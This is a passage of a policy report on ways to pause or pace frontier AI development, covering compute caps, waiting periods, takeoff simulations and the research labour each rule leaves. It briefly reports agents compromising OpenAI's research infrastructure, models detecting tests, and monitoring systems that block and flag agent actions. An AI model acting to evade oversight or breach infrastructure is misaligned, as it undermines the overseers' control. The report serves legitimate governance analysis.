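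Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to organise the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, give a single auditor the power to trigger a pause, or follow a legal requirement. They like the single auditor because it would use the same tests and thresholds for every company and could check compliance through its access to the models. If each company chose its own auditor, a company that was behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

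Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, partly because a company that runs its own tests can choose methods that keep its models below the threshold. An agreement among companies would make pausing binding, but a company could still decide to pay the penalty and carry on. Such an agreement might also break competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to stop developing their products. Separate contracts with one auditor might avoid that problem, though Alaga and Schuett recommend that companies get legal advice first.

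## Limits on using AI to build AI: what simulations of the rules predict

A government could let a developer finish a new model, and even sell it, but forbid the developer from using it to build the next one. Or it could limit how much compute the developer uses for AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI models. Inspectors would then look mainly at what the company's chips are doing. No company has worked under such rules for long, so the evidence comes mostly from simulations of how AI might speed up its own development.

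### Four options from August 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four tentative options for the US government, worked out in about a week.

The first is a temporary pause in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers. Chips that customers don't need would stand idle. This option is a true hold because it leaves no compute for frontier training. The project sees it as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. The project admits that companies could generate training data in advance and use it afterwards, and that their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The pause also leaves no compute for safety research.

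The second option sets two minimums, for example at least 70% of compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Because most research mixes safety and capabilities, a regulator would struggle to separate them. Auditors would instead check that the company publishes the code and results of everything it does with the 25%, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would be paying for work that its competitors could also use.

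Companies may keep their best production code out of any experiment they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to real systems. The project therefore suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share once the rules work. A customer could also bypass the rules by generating training data with a company's model and selling it back, so companies would have to agree not to buy such data or train on customers' data.

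Under the third option, companies could use a model for AI R&D only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape their successors to share their goals. The public would also tend to get new models before the company's own researchers could use them for AI R&D. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept the rule, since they would expect to lose little by it. Auditors would have to judge whether each use of a newer model counts as AI R&D, and exemptions for safety work would make cheating easier.

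The fourth option limits risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit. In the project's example, AI development at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and the rule lowers this to about 40%. With three frontier companies, that comes to roughly 1% per company per month. The project compares this with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

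Risk also accumulates under a monthly limit. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month, the combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months and 64% after 34. Slowing development would therefore not reduce the total risk unless the regulator also lowered the monthly limit.

In August the project considered this fourth option the best in principle, because it rewards any measure that lowers risk, including safer but less efficient designs. But the assessors might be wrong or give in to pressure from companies, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. By December, Lifland preferred limits on compute for now.

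### From two minimums to one cap

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a simpler compute-share rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*: a single cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D. The cap covers any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also serves safety. In their example of an unrestricted company, this work takes 64% of compute, while customers get 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

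A US-only rule could hardly gain more than about a year, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in that time if US companies halted.

Companies would log every job on their chips, and an outside auditor would check the totals. In the website version, Dean and Larsen (2026) warn that this basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

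The cap also loosens as companies add chips. Suppose a company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a rate that some forecasters assume until 2029. After about a year and a half, 15% of its compute would equal 64% of what it had at the start.

### Amodei's waiting period

The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November 2026 resembles the nine-month rule but is much shorter. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei points out that AI companies have used AI for years to write data filters and speed up calculations, but that a model that builds its successor without human involvement would be dangerous. The wait is meant to draw a line somewhere between these two uses of AI.

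The restriction covers only work on capabilities, so researchers could use the new model for safety research from the first day. Inspectors would have to tell safety research from capabilities work, as they would under a cap on post-training.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", according to the commitment quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company may lengthen the wait later and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

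Neither wording sets a measure or threshold for how much better a model must be. The choice of measure and threshold matters because developers improve models in small steps. Suppose the law required a wait for any model more than 5 points above its predecessor on Epoch AI's index. A company could release five models in a row, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 20 points without waiting.

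*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by the LessWrong user annawang (2026), gives a more detailed version that avoids this problem by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The second model in the series would then be 8 points ahead and would have to wait. This version still uses the phrase "substantially more capable", so someone would have to choose how large a lead counts. The wait starts when the developer files the model's fingerprint with an auditor. Since any further training changes the fingerprint, a company could not start the wait with an early copy and then use a better one.

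### How the takeoff simulation works

Most estimates of what these rules would achieve come from the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI development, which follows a leading company through three stages (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025).

1. AI takes over more and more of the company's programming until it can replace all the programmers. The project calls such a system an Automated Coder.
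2. AI gets better at "research taste", which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it is a Superhuman AI Researcher and can do all AI R&D.
3. The AI researchers improve their successors. Later milestones are an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) and then superintelligence.

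The main inputs are human labour, AI labour and compute. Faster programming lets the company set up more experiments, but they all need chips, so it helps less as compute runs short. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. Otherwise the intelligence explosion can stall until the company gets more compute. Some simulated runs reach superintelligence a few months after the second milestone, while others stall in this way.

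The simulation originally used METR's time horizons as the starting point for its first stage, but nobody knows what time horizon would mark an Automated Coder. The August 2026 version, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), can instead use the speed-up that AI gives programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double and extend the trend until it reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder.

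The project simulates a rule by changing these inputs. For the 70% and 25% minimums, it assumed that companies would spend the remaining 5% on capabilities and that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would. In effect, it simulated companies that spend 10% of their compute on capabilities. Most of the resulting delay came early, at relatively low levels of capability. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the compute minimums at first and slower progress later. The project considers later delays more valuable because the risks are greater by then and better AI systems are available to help with safety.

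### Why a 60-day wait gains about four months

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the project's latest simulation. In it, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not delay superintelligence that long.

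The delay is short because the company continues its research during the wait using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delay is still about twice as long as the wait, because each new model comes from research that was also slower.

A much simpler calculation shows both effects. Suppose AI progress is proportional to the ability of the AI that researchers use. Without a wait, ability grows at a constant rate *r*. With a wait of length *L*, researchers always use the AI from *L* earlier, and the growth rate falls to *g*, where

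*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*).

If ability would otherwise double every three months, four doublings take a year and *r* is 2.77 per year. With a 14-day wait, *g* is 2.52, and four doublings take 37 days longer. With a 60-day wait, *g* is 2.00, and they take 142 days longer. These results are close to Gould and Bostock's, but partly by luck, because the three-month doubling time is an assumption.

Other estimates are similar in size.

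| Rule | Source | Projected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks to Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months to Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
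| 15% cap on capabilities R&D | Larsen and Dean | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. If six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability, the six waits would total only 84 days. Even that figure overstates the delay, because it counts each wait as if all research stopped.

### Which assumptions matter most

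In the simple calculation, the speed of takeoff makes little difference to the number of days gained. If ability doubled every six months instead of every three, a 60-day wait would delay four doublings by 152 days instead of 142. The number of doublings matters much more, since eight doublings would give twice the delay. This helps explain why Lifland's delays are longer for later milestones. It also means that a wait introduced when few doublings are left gains little time.

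That may already be a problem. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but have not settled on why the simulation was wrong. Its estimates of how much time a rule would gain deserve similar caution. Its creators said in 2025 that data supported only some of the inputs and the rest were intuitive guesses.

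Lifland's simulations also apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027, an assumption Lifland called generous. Amodei's wording might not cover small improvements, in which case the real delay would be shorter than the simulated one.

A larger disagreement concerns whether AI research is short of labour or of compute. A waiting period makes AI labour slightly worse, while a compute cap cuts experiments as well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters with 8 and calculates research output as

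(*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*,

where *L* is now human labour, *f* is the share of tasks that AI can do, *C* is compute, and *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and compute matter. Suppose the newest model can do 90% of the tasks and the previous one 88%. Going back to the previous model cuts effective labour from 10 times *L* to 8.3 times. With *α* at 0.25, which is within METR's range, research slows by less than 5%.

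Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Under this equation, the same step back slows research by nearly 10%. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably increased its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, so AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If so, rules that restrict research compute look better than rules that restrict the use of new models.

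A cut from 64% to 15% leaves a company with 23% of its former research compute. If labour stays the same, progress falls to roughly 52% of its former speed by Greenblatt's equation and roughly 39% by METR's (with *α* = 0.25 and *ζ* = 0.65). The true slowdown could be larger because AI workers need some of the same chips. By either equation, the cap slows research far more than a short wait does, at least until the company has added enough chips to make up for the cut.

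Some skills may also improve more slowly than the simulation assumes. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the simulation to separate two kinds of research judgement. One is predicting which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, which a company can check fairly easily. The other is judging whether a better test score means a more useful model, which may require months of real use. Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrived in June 2027 when the second skill improved at the same rate as the first, and in February 2029 when it improved at a sixth of that rate. This 20-month delay is much larger than the effect of any waiting period in the table.

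### What the wait is for besides delay

Defenders of a waiting period value it partly as time for testing. In annawang's version, a company may use a new model only for safety testing until the wait ends. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many AIs work together or when one works for a long time. Training could continue during the wait. If training had to stop, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused. An auditor could also release one named model early in an emergency, for example to counter a model already causing damage.

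The 14 days may be more useful as a testing period than the 37 days of delay suggest. A dangerous flaw found in the first week would not yet have affected the code and data behind the next model. Testers might not find the flaw, however, because some models can tell when they are being tested. Lifland also thinks the 14-day experiment is useful practice for longer waits.

Safety research could benefit more from extra compute than from extra time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving compute to safety research delays new capabilities if the compute comes from capabilities research, but not if it comes from customers. In the main version of the model, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from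 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point.

This challenges rules meant mainly to cause delay, but it depends on how much compute improves safety. Gan's model assumes that more safety compute produces knowledge that lowers later risk. If progress on alignment depends instead on a few people having the right idea, or on years of experience with real systems, time is worth more than Gan's figures suggest. The AI Futures Project's 25% minimum hedges between these possibilities because it both adds safety compute and slows capabilities research.

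Even a waiting period requires records of compute, because a company could appear to comply while running the new model on chips that no inspector monitors. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that to enforce nearly any limit on AI R&D, including limits that never mention compute, auditors need verified accounts of how companies use their compute.

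### Slower growth or a fixed level

Under a waiting period or a nine-month rule, the permitted model keeps improving because a better model becomes old enough to use every month. For a nine-month rule, the simple equation gives a delay of about 17 months over four doublings, but ability still grows exponentially. A 15% cap likewise slows research without setting a level at which it must stop. These rules count as pacing under the AI Futures Project's definition, and they would not be enough for a hold.

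*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a freeze, in which a regulator picks a level of capability and bans more capable models from AI R&D while the freeze lasts. elifland and romeo rate compute caps as about equal to or slightly better than lags and freezes. They would ideally combine a cap with a lag or freeze, since a cap slows research at once while the benefits of the other two build up over time. The AI Futures Project had earlier advised against combining its compute shares with its limit on models.

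This kind of freeze fixes the quality of the AI researchers but not of the models they build. In the simple calculation, progress would become steady instead of accelerating, and growth that would have taken one year without the freeze would take 5.4 years. More chips or better human ideas would shorten that time. The newest models would keep improving, and the company could sell them while its own researchers worked with an older one. The AI Futures Project thinks it would be feasible for the United States alone to fix the level permanently only if that level were fairly high. To stop the frontier from rising at all, a regulator would also have to restrict training, as the project's first option does by leaving no compute for it.

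## How much research labour each definition leaves: data from AI companies

When a company trains less, it can use the spare chips to run more copies of the models it already has. Two equations give a first estimate of the research labour it gains:

copies running = inference compute available / compute per copy

labour = copies × speed × quality of work.

If a company goes from spending 20% of its compute on running a fixed model to spending 95%, it can run 95/20 = 4.75 times as many copies and get 4.75 times as much labour. If its engineers also halve the compute each copy needs, it gets 9.5 times as much. Running copies faster helps less if it takes more compute. If each copy runs twice as fast but uses twice the compute, only half as many fit on the chips, so total labour stays the same.

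### One company under six rules

The next table is for a company that uses 20% of its compute for running models, 30% for pretraining, 20% for post-training and 30% for experiments and tests. It shows how much labour the company could have at the start of a hold if it used all the freed compute to run models, assuming both training caps are low enough that permitted runs use almost no compute.

| Definition | Share of compute that can run models | Labour compared with before |
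|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 95%, with 5% kept for tests | 4.75 times |
| Cap on pretraining compute | 50% | 2.5 times |
| Cap on post-training | 40% | 2 times |
| Benchmark ceiling | 20% to 95%, as the company chooses | 1 to 4.75 times |
| Ceiling on elicited capability | 20% to 90%, with 10% kept for heavier testing | 1 to 4.5 times |
| Limit on using new models to build newer ones | 20% | No immediate change |

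The table counts only copies. Under the two ceilings and the pretraining cap, the company can also train models of the same quality that take less compute to run, so labour would keep growing after the first day. Under fixed weights, it has to rely on better scaffolds and more efficient ways of running the old model.

Customers also want some of this labour. If they take 70 of the 95 percentage points under fixed weights, 25 remain for research. A rule that sends all compute to outside customers leaves the company none for its own safety research. Alignment researchers elsewhere could buy access, but they would need the money and could not examine the weights. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, companies could meet a safety minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits, which would at least solve the funding problem.

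### What the labour may do

The definitions also differ in what they allow the extra workers to do. The activities that matter most for a hold are training experimental models, making the frozen model cheaper to run, and specialising it for alignment work.

| Definition | Train experimental models | Make models cheaper to run | Specialise a model for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Only if the rule exempts small models | Yes, if the weights stay the same | Only with prompts, tools and scaffolds |
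| Cap on pretraining compute | Yes, below the cap | Yes, including by distillation | Yes |
| Cap on post-training | Yes, with little later training | Yes, with little retraining | Very little |
| Benchmark ceiling | Yes, below the ceiling | Yes | Yes, if the test score stays low enough |
| Ceiling on elicited capability | Yes, below the ceiling | Yes, but this can raise measured capability | Yes, if tested performance stays low enough |
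| Limit on using new models to build newer ones | Yes, using people and older models | Yes, using people and older models | Yes, if the rule exempts safety work |

A ceiling on elicited capability can interfere with efficiency work if the testers' budget is set in dollars. If engineers halve the cost of running a model, the same budget buys twice as many attempts, and the model may exceed the ceiling even though it hasn't changed. A budget in tokens would avoid this.

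Permission to run experiments may matter more than the number of copies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model of AI research in which labour and experiment compute are about equally important. In that model,

research speed ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

Before the hold, the company in the example uses 20% of its compute for labour and 30% for experiments. Moving to 95% for labour and 5% for experiments would make its research about 11% slower, despite the 4.75-fold rise in labour. An even split would make it about twice as fast. So a hold that bans experiments to get the largest possible AI workforce could produce less research than before.

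Cotra's equation describes work on better algorithms, but alignment research may need fewer chips. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. Extra copies of an AI model are probably more useful for reading code or checking an argument than for testing a new way to train models.

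### What companies and METR observe

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents complete, without further help, research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Staff also changed which tasks they delegated, so better task selection may explain part of the rise.

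*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. This weakness matters for a hold because inference software affects how much compute each copy of a model needs.

In October, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. With 4.75 times as many agents, each researcher would have about 27 agent workdays to direct and check every day. Agents still need this supervision. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* series (2026) found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

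Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how much of the company's AI R&D its model Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

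To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated them. The index gives more weight to tasks that take people longer. If Claude's ratings tend to overstate its own contribution, the 26% figure is too high.

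METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the resulting models' rate of improvement had roughly doubled, to 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Over 11 weeks, METR's team reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The historical baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to a summary by Globaia, a science communication group.

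Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Its view that AI assistance explains most of the speed-up is harder for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and much alignment research is not well specified.

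Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. If both findings are right, the same amount of AI labour may contribute much more to progress at one company than at another.

### From faster progress back to labour

Cotra estimates how much labour METR's finding would require. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods, so to double overall progress through better methods alone, researchers would have to find them two to three times as fast. Finding methods also takes experiments, so labour would have to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

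Cotra compares the effect to giving each Anthropic researcher ten days of working time for every day that passes, which is not equivalent to having ten times as many researchers. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have achieved as much. Large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. The labour formula gives the same result for ten times as many copies as for ten times the speed, but the extra speed is usually worth more.

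Some work may not speed up at all. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that non-coding work can limit the benefit of faster coding, though this is his personal view and some colleagues reject it. If researchers used to spend half their time on non-coding work, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output.

A survey by OpenAI suggests a smaller benefit than Anthropic's staff reported. The median respondent, out of 101, would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the remaining 60% could do the whole team's work, agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Respondents may have been thinking about colleagues they don't want to lose, so neither figure is a good measure of labour.

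### How more labour speeds up creep

AI workers can look for better training methods as well as better safety methods. A definition that leaves more research labour can therefore allow faster capability creep, unless it also restricts how that labour is used.

For the company under a pretraining cap, labour rises 2.5-fold while compute for experiments stays the same. In Cotra's simple model, its search for better methods becomes √2.5 ≈ 1.6 times as fast. If methods had been improving threefold a year, they would now improve nearly sixfold (3^1.6). After one year, the fixed cap would then allow almost twice as much effective compute as the earlier threefold estimate implies. Progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find, but the cap also lets the company train better AI researchers, which would counteract the slowdown.

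A benchmark ceiling has a similar problem, since the larger workforce can improve whatever the benchmark doesn't measure. If the hold fixes the weights, the company cannot use a new training method until the hold ends, but its workers can improve scaffolds immediately. Limiting the use of new models in AI R&D weakens the feedback more directly, but people and older models can continue the research.

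OpenAI's recent models offer some evidence that the feedback has begun. Researchers interviewed for the November instalment credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

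Rules that restrict one use of compute may move it to another. In August 2026 OpenAI required staff to run Astra in more secure research environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, reinforcement learning workloads used 59.2% less compute for Astra-class models and 17.2% more for other models. The increase replaced about 85% of the loss, and these figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI describes the pattern as consistent with researchers moving their work to models the new restrictions didn't cover.

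A company in a hold would have the same incentive on a much larger scale. If the rule frees most of its chips and doesn't restrict their use, the company will probably use many of them for the most profitable research it can still do, which may well be preparing for the first model after the hold.

### Separating safety research from capability research

A rule that lets AI workers do safety research but forbids capability research would be hard to enforce. As the AI Futures Project points out, companies know much more about their own work than a regulator does, and most research mixes safety and capability work.

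Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide its training. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also made language models far more useful as products. Similarly, a program that finds errors in an AI's reasoning could catch a dishonest model, choose the best of a thousand answers, or supply the reward for training a better model. An inspector who watched the team build the program could not know how the company would use it.

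The project's answer is compulsory publication. This removes most of the incentive to cheat, because a company would have to share any capability gains with its competitors. Those competitors also have the expertise and the motive to notice omissions.

Researchers could still withhold particular details, such as code that reveals a model's design, if outside auditors gave permission. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability gains were still published. The AI Futures Project suggests an alternative in which the research stays private. Auditors would check that it concerns safety and estimate how much the company could gain from using it in its frontier models, and regulators would adjust the required share of compute according to those estimates. This alternative protects production code better, but it requires the judgements that publication was meant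 to avoid.

Publishing research suits a slowdown better than it suits a hold. Publication removes a company's private advantage, which matters when companies are racing, but a published training method can improve everyone's systems, including those in countries outside the agreement. It also doesn't entirely remove the incentive to develop new methods, because a company with far more chips than its rivals may gain the most from a method that everyone knows.

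Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders need this kind of information to judge whether AI labour is speeding up capability research, but publishing it could itself speed up that research. In a hold, it would be safer to give such material to auditors and publish only the safety results, even though auditors would then have to separate those results from the rest. Publishing everything makes more sense when the hold also prevents companies from using new training methods, as a freeze on weights does.

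### A level that is too low or too high

This labour is worth little if the frozen models are too weak to do useful alignment work. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a similar objection to a pause in 2023. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing close to a general AI system to study, and they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. Belrose thought this work had achieved very little. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would survive because nobody could test them on better models.

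Critics replied that the progress Belrose credited to experiments on real models might be superficial. Human feedback can teach a model to behave like a pleasant character without giving it the intended goals. The failure of the early theories could also mean that alignment is very hard, in which case their failure would be a poor argument for building more capable AI quickly.

Belrose was writing about human researchers who needed models to study. During a hold in 2026, models would also work as researchers, and OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much research labour an early freeze would lose. If OpenAI had frozen its agents in March, they would have kept completing 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks instead of reaching 46%. But 4.75 times as many March agents as October agents would have completed about 109 of these tasks for every 46 the October agents completed. For four-to-eight-hour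 tasks, the March agents would have completed about 62 for every 35.

These figures are based on the assumptions that March and October agents need the same compute and get the same mix of tasks, and that somebody can easily recognise failed work. They are a reason to freeze early when the research consists of many tasks that the models can already do, but they are of little use for a problem that requires a new idea. Even in October, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", and running more copies of the same agents would produce more slop to check.

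Carlsmith raises the opposite worry, that any model able to transform alignment research might already be too dangerous. OpenAI has had a milder warning of this danger. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that its training runs depended on. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These models were doing research when Claude's share of the work was approaching a quarter. The evidence so far supports using them under close supervision, but it is much weaker support for giving them several times as much work with the same number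 of supervisors.

In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and a real-time system blocked about 0.002% of them, or at least 20,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sent the most serious, about 50, to human reviewers. If there were 4.75 times as much labour and the rates stayed the same, that system would flag about 475,000 transcripts a week, and reviewers would have to read nearly 240 of them. Some of the compute freed by a hold would therefore have to be used to monitor the new workers.
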